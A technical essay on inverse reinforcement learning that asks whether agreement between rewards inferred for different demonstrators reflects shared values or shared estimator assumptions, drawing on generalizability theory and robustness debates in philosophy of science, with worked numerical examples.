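# Whether Agreement Among Inferred Rewards Reflects Shared Values or Shared Estimator Assumptions

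## Inferring rewards from behaviour, and what agreement is taken to show

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person, an animal or a machine values from what it does. Researchers have applied it to drivers, pilots, pedestrians and laboratory mice. In a simple case, an analyst records two drivers on the same motorway and runs the same IRL software on each recording. For each driver, the software returns weights for speed, keeping away from other cars and steering smoothly. The two sets of weights nearly match, so the analyst concludes that the drivers want the same things.

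The conclusion may be right, but the lists could also match because the software had little room to return anything else, whoever was driving. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis on how machines can learn people's preferences, contains a real example. The weights for keeping to the lane centre and staying clear of the road's edge varied widely between users, while the weights for speed and avoiding collisions were very similar. The author takes the similarity as a sign that people generally prefer safe and efficient driving, but also remarks that the learned weights lay very close together because they represent legal driving, a very small part of the space of possible rewards. The spread on lane position is evidence for shared preferences, since the method could evidently find differences between these people. Both explanations fit the results for speed and collisions,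 and recording more law-abiding drivers would not show which is correct.

### Policies, rewards and Bayes' rule

The demonstrator is the person, animal or system whose behaviour the analyst observes. At each moment the demonstrator is in a state, s (for a driver, the positions and speeds of the nearby cars), and takes an action, a (brake, accelerate, change lane). The environment dynamics are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the present state and action, and they cover both how quickly the car slows down and how other drivers react. A reward function, R, assigns a number to each state and action to represent how much the demonstrator values that combination. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, so with γ = 0.95 a reward twenty steps away counts for a little over a third of the same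 reward now. A policy is the rule the demonstrator acts by, given as the probability of each action in each state.

Given a reward function, a discount rate and the dynamics, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that collects the most reward. IRL goes the other way. The analyst has the behaviour and wants R, and the natural tool is Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

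The last term, P(R), is the prior, the weight each candidate reward carries before the analyst looks at any behaviour. The likelihood, P(behaviour | R), is the probability of the recorded behaviour if R were what the demonstrator valued. P(R | behaviour), the weight each candidate carries after the analyst has seen the behaviour, is proportional to (∝) the product of the two. Dividing that product by a constant, the same for every candidate, makes the probabilities sum to one. A lot of IRL software returns only the best candidate, the inferred reward, instead of the full distribution.

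Bayes' rule does not supply the likelihood. For that the analyst needs a rationality model, an assumed rule by which a reward function turns into behaviour. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

P(a | s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking a in s and then acting optimally. The function exp is the exponential, and β is a positive number that sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses the better action. This time the ∝ leaves out division by the sum of exp(β Q(s, a)) over all the actions available in s. Suppose a driver's Q is 1 for staying behind a lorry and 2 for overtaking. The driver overtakes 73% of the time with β = 1, about 95% of the time with β = 3, and about half the time with β close to zero. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all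 recorded choices.

Economists reached nearly the same formula in a different way. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the two literatures side by side. It uses β for the discount rate, which can confuse people who read across the two fields. In the economic version, choices look random because the chooser knows things that the analyst cannot see. In the usual IRL reading, the chooser is a noisy optimiser who sometimes errs. So a driver who passes up a good chance to overtake has either made a mistake or noticed something missing from the recording, and the formula treats the two cases almost identically.

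### What the analyst fixes beforehand

The two formulas leave many choices open, and the analyst must make them before the software can run. The full procedure that results is the estimator, which has six parts.

- The feature set is the list of measured properties on which the inferred reward may depend. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the reward is a weighted sum of features that the researchers selected, with weights they assumed to be constant. For *Culturally-attuned AI*, a study that infers altruistic values from how people play a game, the researchers picked features by heuristics, because those features help in solving the game.
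- The prior may be explicit, or it may sit inside a restriction. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026), the researchers allowed no weight below zero, so two drivers could never come out with opposite signs on any feature.
- The normalisation is a convention that picks one reward out of the many that fit the behaviour equally well, for instance by fixing the overall size of the weights. Analysts need one because rewards mostly lack identifiability, meaning that even unlimited behaviour would not single one out.
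- The rationality model includes the value of β and how far ahead the demonstrator plans.
- The assumed environment consists of the states, actions, dynamics and discount rate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that analysts often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to establish afterwards which rate the demonstrator used.
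- The fitting algorithm brings its own settings, such as step size, stopping rule and random starting values. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that too large a step size changed which flight states came out as the most valuable.

"Beforehand" is a slight idealisation. Chen and colleagues used the data from 3,325 flights to adjust the boundaries between their flight states. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, fitted a model to the behaviour of people crossing a simulated road and overtaking on a simulated highway. They chose the training length of one component partly by how well its measures of planning depth agreed across reruns. This is a defensible way to choose a setting, but it means that the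 agreement across reruns is partly a result of that choice.

When the same estimator infers rewards for both drivers, the two fits share all six parts. They also share any misspecification, meaning a mismatch between what the estimator assumes and how the behaviour came about. If the misspecification pushes both inferred rewards in the same direction, it is a common error, and comparing the rewards will not reveal it.

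### Why stability stands in for a true reward

Sometimes the true reward is known. In chess it is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In a simulation, the analyst can write down a reward function, generate behaviour from it, and check whether the estimator infers the same function. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of methods for modelling travel, reserves the word "recovery" for tests on data whose generating parameters the analyst knows.

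No such record exists for people. Asking them produces a second measurement with its own problems, and Kim and colleagues point out that parameters estimated from laboratory tasks often correlate only weakly with what people report in questionnaires. Predicting behaviour accurately does not show that the inferred reward is correct either, because different pairs of reward and planning process can produce the same behaviour. Tran and colleagues note that a travel model can match the routes people take without recovering their preferences.

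Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when engineers use IRL to help a robot copy a skill, the inferred reward need not match what the demonstrator wanted, so long as the robot learns well. The match matters a good deal when the inferred reward has to hold up under new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish consumers' preferences under a very high tax on new cars and used them to predict the effects of lower taxes, although the tax had varied little in the past. A wrong reward that happened to fit present purchases could go unnoticed until the tax changed.

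So researchers instead check whether the inferred reward stays stable when they vary something. Chen and colleagues wanted to score how well pilots fly an approach, but the quality of an approach, they write, "has no ground-truth label". One of their research questions was therefore whether the inferred reward is stable under different definitions of an expert pilot.

### Between demonstrators, between sessions, between datasets

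Any check for agreement between inferred rewards has to ignore differences that change no preference between policies, such as multiplication by a positive number. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes explicit that this rescaling leaves behaviour unchanged. One driver's weights can therefore be exactly double another's while both rank every way of driving the same.

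Comparing demonstrators, as the analyst with two drivers did, bears most directly on shared values. To test whether preferences generalise across people, the researchers in the side-by-side navigation study refitted their model ten times, each time leaving out one pair of drivers and scoring the weights on that pair's choices. On the full data, the fitted weights reached a log-likelihood of −3.346, against −3.786 for equal weights and −4.774 for random choice (closer to zero is better). Weights that carry over to a new pair are useful for building a vehicle, but they do not show whether the drivers share values or only a vehicle, a companion to keep level with and a set of possible movements. The researchers also did not treat the fitted weights as final. They set several weights differently in the working planner, because a fit to single instants cannot capture effects that build up over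 a run, such as two vehicles swapping sides.

A comparison between sessions uses rewards inferred from the same demonstrator on different days, say Monday and Friday. The person has the same habits and blind spots both times, which makes agreement more likely. Disagreement does not necessarily mean that the person's values have changed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on modelling human error in reward inference assumes that a person's policy is fixed over time, but a driver who is still getting to know a road will behave differently on Friday while wanting the same things as on Monday. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier findings that parameters from laboratory tasks show limited stability between sessions.

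In a comparison between datasets, the analyst fits the same estimator to different collections of behaviour, which may or may not come from the same people. In the pilot study, for example, Chen and colleagues first treated as expert the fifth of their training flights that spent the most time in the nominal state, a steady descent with steady heading and speed. They then chose experts again by how smooth the raw flight measurements were. The two expert sets overlapped by only 6.2%, yet the two inferred rewards ordered the 27 flight states almost identically (Kendall rank correlation 0.91, where 1 means identical order).

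The test was less demanding than the low overlap between the sets suggests. Both fits used the same ten features, the same discount rate of 0.95 and the same rationality model, on flights along a single route from Lhasa to Chengdu. Aircraft were in the nominal state for about 90% of all recorded seconds. Under the first definition, expert flights averaged 95.4% of their time there and the remaining flights 92.6%, so nearly any selection of flights would have looked much like any other. Chen and colleagues attribute the high agreement to their method, which matches feature totals over a whole expert set rather than individual flights. When they refitted the reward from fifteen random starting points, the results agreed with one another at 0.89 on average, so swapping the expert set changed the reward about as little as changing the random start. This could happen because skilled pilots all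 value the same things, or because the estimator gives much the same answer for any uneventful approach.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before IRL existed, since nobody can directly inspect a trait such as intelligence or honesty to check whether a test has measured it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, drew the distinction that fits best here. Reliability is the agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by "maximally similar methods". Validity, whether a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, shows in the agreement between two attempts by "maximally different methods". Campbell and Fiske treat the difference between the two as a matter of degree. Giving people the same test twice in quick succession is near the reliability end, and correlating two halves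 of one test is slightly nearer to validity, because the questions in the halves are not quite identical.

In one of their examples, which used data from 1934, classmates' ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy had a reliability of 0.82 but correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The word-association test had a reliability of only 0.28, but even with that much noise, the correlation could have been as high as about 0.48. The test mostly did not pick up whatever the classmates were rating so consistently.

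Common checks on inferred rewards are closer to tests of reliability than of validity. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) fitted reward weights to driving data fifteen times, changing only the random starting values, and tracked where the weights settled. The researchers also observed that the results matched their own experience of how drivers with right of way behave. Intuition is at least a different method from the estimator, but here it belongs to the people who built the estimator.

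The two drivers at the start don't fit the scheme well. A reliability coefficient is a correlation over many people, so a test that gave everybody the same score would not count as reliable. A direct comparison of two drivers' reward weights has no such safeguard, because an estimator that returned the same weights for everybody would make any two drivers appear to agree.

Kim and colleagues went some way towards testing validity by changing part of the estimator. They inferred each participant's reward twice from the same episodes, once with a standard method that assumes people plan over the full horizon and once with their own method, which assumes people look a limited number of steps ahead that varies with the situation. The two rewards correlated at about 0.75 on the pedestrian task and 0.86 on the highway task. Reruns of a single method correlated at roughly 0.80 to 0.85 and 0.83 to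 0.88 respectively, so changing the planning assumption reduced agreement only slightly. This is decent evidence that the inferred reward does not depend on that one assumption. However, both methods use the same description of each situation and the same adversarial training scheme, which learns the reward by distinguishing a participant's actions from a model's. The correlations are also computed across situations within each participant, so they do not show whether one person's two rewards are more alike than the rewards of two different people.

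## How much agreement a shared estimator can produce

Whether a correlation of 0.8 between two people's inferred rewards is high depends on what the correlation would be if they had no values in common. When both rewards come from the same estimator, this baseline can also be nearly 0.8.

### Five components of an inferred reward

Take a long list of driving situations, and let the estimator give each situation a number for each driver. A simple model treats the number for driver i in situation x as a sum:

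R_i(x) = S(x) + B(x) + E(x) + P_i(x) + N_i(x)

S stands for the values that all the drivers share, such as not wanting to hit anyone. B is common human bias. If people generally underestimate how fast they are closing on a slower car, they brake late, and an estimator that assumes accurate perception will infer that they are all comfortable with short gaps. E is the estimator artefact, which the estimator adds for every driver. If the feature set leaves out the bends in the road, the estimator may infer that every driver likes moderate speeds when the bends impose them. B and E are both common errors. P_i is whatever driver i values and the others do not, and N_i is noise from chance events in one recording.

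Suppose the five components are independent, so that knowing one of them in a given situation tells the analyst nothing about the others. Their variances (how much each one changes from situation to situation) then add up. Let these be 0.1 for shared values, 0.3 for common human bias, 0.4 for the estimator artefact, 0.1 for personal values and 0.1 for noise, which makes 1.0 in total. Two drivers have the first three components in common, so their inferred rewards correlate at

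(0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4) / 1.0 = 0.80

Now take the shared values away and leave everything else as it was:

(0.3 + 0.4) / 0.9 = 0.78

Even an analyst who knew the 0.78 in advance would need roughly 1,100 independent situations to distinguish it from 0.80 at the usual 5% significance level. In practice, the analyst sees only the 0.80 and has nothing to compare it with.

The inferred rewards also describe the drivers poorly. Driver i values S + P_i, which has a variance of 0.2 and correlates with the inferred reward at √0.2, or about 0.45. The two inferred rewards therefore resemble each other much more than either resembles what its driver values.

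The variances are invented for illustration, and other choices would give different correlations. A more accurate estimator could easily produce less agreement. If B and E together had a variance of 0.05 instead of 0.7, the two drivers would correlate at 0.43. But without shared values the correlation would be 0.20, so 0.43 would be much stronger evidence of shared values than the original 0.80.

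Independence is also a strong assumption. Researchers tend to pick features that they think people care about, so E may partly line up with S, and some of the agreement that the estimator produces would be correct. E and S could also cancel. A real estimator need not add the same error for everyone, since a wrong rationality model may distort one person's inferred reward more than another's. This matters most when the analyst compares estimates for the same person.

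### The same drivers on two days

Suppose an estimator infers the weight that each of many drivers puts on speed, once from Monday's recordings and again from Friday's. It assumes that everyone plans thirty seconds ahead. Some drivers plan only five seconds ahead, so they come up fast behind slower traffic, and on both days the estimator attributes this to a preference for speed. Drivers who plan further ahead than that get a smaller error, or one in the opposite direction. Suppose also that, across drivers, 0.2 of the variance in the inferred weight comes from what they value, 0.6 from this personal distortion, which the estimator repeats every session, and 0.2 from noise.

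The Monday and Friday weights share both the values and the distortion, so the retest correlation is (0.2 + 0.6) / 1.0 = 0.8. If Friday's weights instead come from a second estimator, whose distortions are just as large but unrelated to the first's, the two sets of weights share only the values and the correlation falls to 0.2.

More recordings would not help much. Averaging ten sessions from the first estimator would raise the reliability of the weights from 0.8 to 0.98, but their correlation with what the drivers really value would only rise from 0.45 to 0.49. That correlation could not pass 0.5 however many sessions the analyst added, because averaging removes the noise but not the distortion.

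### Holding a condition of measurement fixed

Psychologists have a framework for this problem called generalizability theory, which Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam set out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). It starts from the idea, quoted by Shavelson and Webb in *Generalizability Theory* (1981), that a score is only one of many that would have served the same purpose. Someone who uses a test score to make a decision would usually have accepted one from another tester or another morning. The ideal score would be the test taker's average over all acceptable observations, which the theory calls the universe score. Each set of similar conditions, such as all acceptable testers, is a facet.

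Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* works through an invented writing test in which people write essays on several prompts and several raters mark every essay. Lasting differences between people contribute a variance of 0.25. Error contributes another 0.15 from people doing better on some prompts than on others, 0.04 from raters ranking people differently, and 0.12 from everything else. With three prompts and two raters, these errors shrink to 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02. The generalizability coefficient, the counterpart of a reliability, is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74.

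A second investigator takes the same figures but plans to reuse the same three prompts every time. A person who does well on those prompts will now do well on every repetition, so the 0.05 counts as part of the universe score instead of as error. The coefficient becomes 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.04) = 0.88 for the same essays and marks. Brennan warns that this investigator cannot draw conclusions about different prompts.

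Real data can show a larger effect. Shavelson and Webb describe a study of twenty disaster survivors in which two interviewers spoke to each survivor and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Lasting differences between survivors had an estimated variance of 1.84. The variance from the interaction between survivor and interviewer was almost as large, at 1.82, meaning that survivors' relative scores depended on who interviewed them. For one interviewer and one rater, the coefficient was 0.33. A clinic that always sent the same interviewer, and treated that interviewer's effect on relative scores as real differences between survivors, would calculate 0.66 from the same figures.

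An IRL estimator is in the same position as that interviewer. In the Monday and Friday example, the retest correlation of 0.8 is the coefficient for an analyst who will only ever use this one estimator. For an analyst who would have accepted others, the coefficient is 0.2, and raising it to 0.8 would require averaging sixteen estimators with unrelated distortions, each run on its own session. Brennan points out that if every facet is fixed, all error is zero by definition, and adds, "No measurement procedure is that precise!" Rerunning the same deterministic software on the same recording gives this kind of perfect agreement.

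The analyst must decide which other estimators are acceptable, and generalizability theory gives no formula for doing so. Loevinger (1965) objected to treating test items as a random sample because experts select them, and experts select estimators too. Shavelson and Webb answer this objection with the statistician Bruno de Finetti's concept of exchangeability, under which a facet may count as random if the conditions the investigator did not observe could replace those observed. By that standard, an analyst who would have been just as happy with another discount rate has little reason to treat the chosen one as fixed.

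In simulations by Smith (1978), which Shavelson and Webb review, stable estimates of a facet's contribution required at least eight conditions of that facet. So an analyst who tries two estimators will get only a rough idea of how much the choice of estimator affects the result.

### How reliability and validity pull apart

Cronbach and colleagues wrote that their generalizability theory "blurs the distinction between reliability and validity". Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues quote this remark in *Clarifying the Scope of Generalizability Theory for Multifaceted Assessment* when they argue that the theory can help with both. Kane (1982), in *A Sampling Model for Validity*, had already used the theory to work out how the two are related.

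Kane defines an attribute by the universe of observations that would count as evidence about it, and validity as how accurately a score estimates the average over that universe. Most procedures are standardised, meaning they fix some conditions and so sample only part of the universe. Standardising makes repeated measurements agree more, which raises reliability. But it can also lower validity, because error caused by the fixed conditions becomes constant instead of averaging out.

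Suppose the analyst picked a new estimator for every session, each with its own unrelated distortions. Monday's and Friday's weights would then correlate at only 0.2, but the average of ten such sessions would correlate with the drivers' real weights on speed at about 0.85, compared with 0.49 for ten sessions of the fixed estimator. A researcher who chose between the two procedures by their retest correlations would therefore choose the less accurate one.

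### What agreement does to the odds

How far agreement should move an analyst depends on two probabilities:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agreement | shared values) / P(agreement | no shared values)

Suppose strong agreement (say, a correlation above 0.75) appears in 95% of cases where demonstrators share values and in 70% of cases where they do not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36. Seeing strong agreement would raise an analyst's probability that the demonstrators share values from 50% to 58%, or from 10% to 13%.

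Making the method more sensitive would barely help, because even if shared values always led to agreement, the 58% would only rise to 59%. It would help much more to reduce the 70% chance of agreement without shared values. If a stricter test lowered it to 10%, for example by changing the estimator between demonstrators or by checking it on demonstrators with nothing in common, the likelihood ratio would be 9.5. An analyst who started at even odds would then reach 90%, and one who started at 10% would reach about 51%.

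Disagreement is stronger evidence than agreement. With the original figures, it appears in 5% of cases with shared values and 30% of cases without, so observing it would lower an analyst's probability of shared values from 50% to 14%. Published agreement among rewards from one estimator is thus weaker evidence of shared values than it looks, while a failure to agree would be worth reporting prominently.

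Repeating a weak test on more pairs of drivers may add little or no evidence if every test uses the same estimator. If ten pairs gave ten independent results, each with a ratio of 1.36, the odds would rise to about 21 to 1, or 95%. But if the 70% means that seven in ten estimators of this kind make any two drivers agree, an analyst using one of those seven will find that every pair agrees, and ten pairs will support shared values no better than one did.

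### Independent lies

Philosophers of science have argued about this point under the name of robustness, which a result has when researchers reach it by several different means. The discussion goes back to a problem in ecology, where population biologists use heavily simplified models and it can be hard to know whether a result comes from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, proposed treating the same problem with several models that share one biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to similar results, the result probably does not depend on the details of any one model. Levins summarized this idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", a phrase philosophers still quote.

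Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calculated that if m ways of reaching a result each have probability p of being wrong, and their failures are independent, the probability that all of them are wrong is p^m. Ten such methods that each mislead 70% of the time would all mislead at once less than 3% of the time. This calculation depends on independence, and Wimsatt described a case in which a whole field had wrongly assumed it.

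The case concerns group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups as well as on individuals. The biologist Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all predicted that group selection would matter only in rare circumstances. Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles, in which group selection was strong enough to overwhelm opposing individual selection. Returning to the models, Wade found five recurring assumptions, each biologically unrealistic and each enough on its own to count heavily against group selection. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. One assumption let groups differ in how long they lasted but not in how fast they reproduced, although differences in reproduction affect selection much more.

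The models' agreement looked convincing because they differed in most of their other simplifications. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so its opponents had not rigged the models. Wimsatt blames reductionist habits of thought that both camps shared, and calls the result pseudorobustness. An experiment exposed the mistake, and there is no reason to think a thirteenth model built the same way would have. Estimators that all assume Boltzmann rationality with a long planning horizon could fail in the same way, even if different teams wrote them and chose different features.

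Stegenga and Menon make this point more generally in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*. They show that lines of evidence can rely on different materials, assumptions or theories without being probabilistically independent. Lines of evidence that depend on different materials can even support a hypothesis less strongly together than one of them would alone.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, raised a more basic objection. Levins's recipe requires a common assumption, so the models cannot be independent. And if the modellers know that every model is false, it is unclear why a result that all the models imply should be true, since it may reflect only something they have in common. The exception is the unusual case in which the modellers know that one of the models is true, but not which one. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*,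 summarises the charge as one of "nonempirical" confirmation, meaning confirmation without observing the world.

The objection fits IRL only in part. Analysts do know that their rationality models are false as descriptions of people. But an estimator, unlike a predator-prey equation, uses recorded behaviour, and the drivers might have behaved so differently that even a crude estimator would have distinguished them. The objection applies to the extent that the output comes from the estimator and not from the recorded behaviour. In the first example, that extent is the E of 0.4.

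Levins's defenders mostly retreated to a weaker claim. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, complained that a formal analysis of finished models misses how scientists build and revise them. Plutynski (2004), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, argued that robustness is a tool for something close to confirmation. Weisberg and others held that agreement supports a conditional conclusion that, other things being equal, the result will hold in a real system if the models' common core does. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a later defence, grants that robust models violate the usual independence condition and that agreement among models does not by itself show that their shared result is true. The conditional claim applies well to IRL. Agreement between two drivers' rewards can support the claim that they share values if people plan and choose as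 the estimator assumes, but whether they do remains an open question.

### Ruling out a named rival

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that independence is the wrong requirement. The paper's main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of one plant moving in water and suspected that their unusual size and shape were responsible. He tried the pollen of other plants, and the grains still moved. To test whether a vital force in living matter was the cause, he tried powdered minerals, which also moved. The physicist Jean Perrin could eventually conclude that the motion came from the fluid itself.

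These experiments were far from independent. They used the same liquid and the same way of suspending the particles, so a fault in one would probably have been a fault in all. They were still good evidence, because each one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. Schupbach therefore counts a new test as usefully diverse if the favoured hypothesis strongly predicts the same result again while a rival hypothesis strongly predicts that the result will disappear.

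The probability derivation in the paper shows what such a test is worth. Let the favoured hypothesis be that the drivers share values. The rival is that the estimator alone made them agree, and a third, catch-all possibility covers every other cause, including common human bias. Each gets a weight equal to its prior probability times the probability of the agreement that the analyst has already seen. With even odds and the 95% and 70% used above, shared values have a weight of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. The other two have 0.35 between them; say 0.30 for the estimator and 0.05 for the rest. The probability of shared values is

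0.475 / (0.475 + 0.30 + 0.05) = 58%

Now the analyst changes the suspect part of the estimator and the drivers still agree. The rival predicted that they would not, so its weight drops to about zero:

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05) = 90%

The gain from ruling out a rival explanation depends on how credible it was before the test. Suppose the analyst instead refits the same estimator from new random starting values, and the hypothesis that a lucky start caused the agreement had a weight of only 0.01 within that total. Ruling it out raises the probability from 57.6% to 58.3%. This is why many robustness checks together can add very little, while a single well-chosen one can settle most of the question.

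Shared values and an estimator that forces agreement could both be present. Schupbach treats this case separately, arguing that compatible hypotheses can still compete if accepting one means that the evidence no longer supports the other. If the estimator would have made any two drivers agree, their agreement is uninformative, and the analyst should stay at 50% confidence that they share values. If it would not have, suppose that agreement raises the analyst's confidence to 90%. An analyst who, having seen the result, thinks the estimator is 80% likely to force agreement should then be at 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%. Showing that the estimator does not force agreement would raise this to 90%.

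Kim and colleagues' comparison of two planning assumptions ruled out one rival explanation, that the assumption of full-horizon planning had determined the reward. It did not rule out any explanation based on what their two methods had in common.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that Schupbach's account has limits when results come from models rather than experiments. One difference is that Brown could rule out life as the cause of the motion he saw by using a mineral, which has no life in it. An analyst who drops one rationality model has to replace it with another, which may be wrong in the same direction. If people are swayed by how a choice looks and neither model allows for it, switching models does not rule out this shared error as the reason their results agree.

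### Why analysts keep the estimator fixed

An analyst who wants to know whether one driver cares more about speed than another still needs to use the same estimator for both. Otherwise, the difference between their inferred rewards will include the difference between the estimators.

The five-part model puts a number on this. Subtract one driver's inferred reward from the other's, and everything common to both disappears:

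R_1 − R_2 = (P_1 − P_2) + (N_1 − N_2)

With the variances above, the difference has a variance of 0.4, half from personal values and half from noise. With two estimators whose artefacts are unrelated, E no longer cancels and adds 0.8, so personal values account for only a sixth of the variance.

Using a fixed estimator for everyone makes agreement weak evidence of shared values, but it makes differences stronger evidence that people's values differ. An artefact that is constant across people cannot explain why their inferred rewards differ, as users' did on lane-keeping in the preference-learning thesis.

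Generalizability theory similarly distinguishes relative from absolute decisions. As Shavelson and Webb explain, a hard test form lowers everybody's score equally, which preserves the ranking but misstates how much each person knows. In Brennan's writing test, the standard error is 0.30 for comparisons between people and 0.35 for statements about a person's level. In the same way, a constant artefact can make the absolute claim "Ann and Ben both put safety first" false without affecting the relative claim "Ann values speed more than Ben."

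However, the subtraction removes only errors that are the same for everyone. The personal distortion in the Monday and Friday example differs from driver to driver, so it remains. Its variance was 0.6, compared with 0.2 for what the drivers really valued, so three quarters of the repeatable variation in their speed weights would come from how far ahead they plan. The estimator would treat it as variation in how much they like speed, and the same variation would appear in the estimates from Friday's recordings.

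## Shared priors, normalisations and feature sets

A shared prior pulls every demonstrator's inferred reward towards the same values, most strongly when there is little behavioural data. Suppose an analyst infers the weight that each of two drivers puts on speed. The prior for each weight is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so the analyst starts out fairly sure that drivers like speed. The recordings are short, and estimates from them alone have a standard error of 3. These estimates are +5 for the first driver and −5 for the second.

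Bayes' rule weights each source by its precision, which is one over its variance. The prior has a precision of 1 and the recordings have 1/9, so

posterior mean = (1 × 2 + 1/9 × estimate) / (1 + 1/9) = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × estimate

The inferred weight on speed is 2.30 for the first driver and 1.30 for the second. Based on the recordings alone, the weights would be ten units apart, on opposite sides of zero. The analyst would give a 91% probability that the second driver likes speed, compared with about 5% without the prior.

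The simplest way to measure this effect is to compare the posterior with the prior. In this example the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.95, so the recordings have removed only about a tenth of the variance. Reporting that figure next to 2.30 and 1.30 would show readers that the similarity came from the prior.

When the reward has many weights, the analyst can also compute the agreement between random draws from the prior, without using any behavioural data. Suppose the prior means vary across features with a variance of 4, and the standard deviation around each is still 1. Two draws then correlate across features at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. Now take two drivers whose true weights also have a variance of 4 but are unrelated to the prior and to each other. With a standard error of 3, their posterior means still correlate at 0.96. Posterior means vary less than single draws, so the fair comparison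 uses one random draw from each driver's posterior. Those draws correlate at 0.76, slightly below the 0.80 from the prior alone.

With a hundred times as much driving data, the standard error would fall to 0.3 and the two estimated speed weights would be 4.75 and −4.42. A shared prior does little harm when the data are that informative, and it can help when they are less so. If the analyst built the prior from thousands of earlier drivers and it describes the population well, 1.30 is a better guess at the second driver's weight than −5. But the similarity between 2.30 and 1.30 still comes from the earlier drivers, so it is not evidence that these two drivers value speed similarly.

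Differences between people should also be interpreted carefully if the analyst has more data on some than on others. A third driver with long recordings, an estimate of +3 and a standard error of 0.5 would get an inferred weight of 2.80. That is higher than the first driver's 2.30, even though the first driver has the higher estimate from the recordings alone.

### Priors that look neutral

Analysts often centre the prior on zero. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) does this on the grounds that it is generally safer to assume no reward in states with little information than to assume incentives in states nobody can reach. This is sensible, but it makes all the agents appear to agree about states that none of them visits. Averaging agreement over every state counts those matching zeros, so the score should leave out states where the posterior has barely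 moved from the prior.

A flat prior also builds in assumptions about behaviour. A common one gives equal weight to every reward function whose values lie between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that in some environments this prior makes certain policies more likely than others. For example, a very patient traveller might choose between staying permanently in a town with one restaurant and moving permanently to a town with two. If the rewards of the three restaurants are independent draws from the same flat distribution, the best one is in the second town two times out of three. So before the analyst has observed any travellers, the prior implies that two thirds of them will move.

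Lazzati and Metelli replace this prior with one that bounds the values the rewards lead to, instead of the rewards themselves, and show that it makes all the relevant policies equally likely. They add that this may no longer hold once the environment changes. They then average over all the rewards that fit a demonstrator's behaviour. For one common rationality model, the average after rescaling is log π(a|s), the log of the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. So with a prior that favours no policy, the inferred reward is just a record of the behaviour, and two people's rewards will agree exactly as much as their behaviour does.

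Some estimators contain an implicit prior. Maximum-margin IRL looks for the reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Rawat and Rust cite a 2007 proof by Ramachandran and Amir that this gives the same answer as Bayesian inference with a Laplacian prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and so favours rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, state their prior openly. One of their algorithms, for rewards that change over time, returns the reward that fits the behaviour with the fewest changes. If an analyst used it on two people and found that both had steady preferences, the steadiness would come partly from the algorithm's assumption.

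### Many rewards for one policy

The log π reward belongs to a much larger family. Under maximum-entropy choice, a close relative of Boltzmann rationality, the probability of each action satisfies

log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s)

V(s) is the total value that the demonstrator expects from state s onwards, and E[V(s')] is its average over the states that may come next. (The β of the earlier formula is set to 1, since it only rescales the reward.) Rearranging gives

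r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

With unlimited recordings the analyst would know π and the dynamics, but not V. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that for any function ν, exactly one reward function would make a demonstrator behave as recorded and have ν as their value function. With 100 states and 5 actions, for example, there are 500 rewards to infer. The five action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the behaviour supplies only 400 independent numbers, and the other 100 are the values of ν, one for each state.

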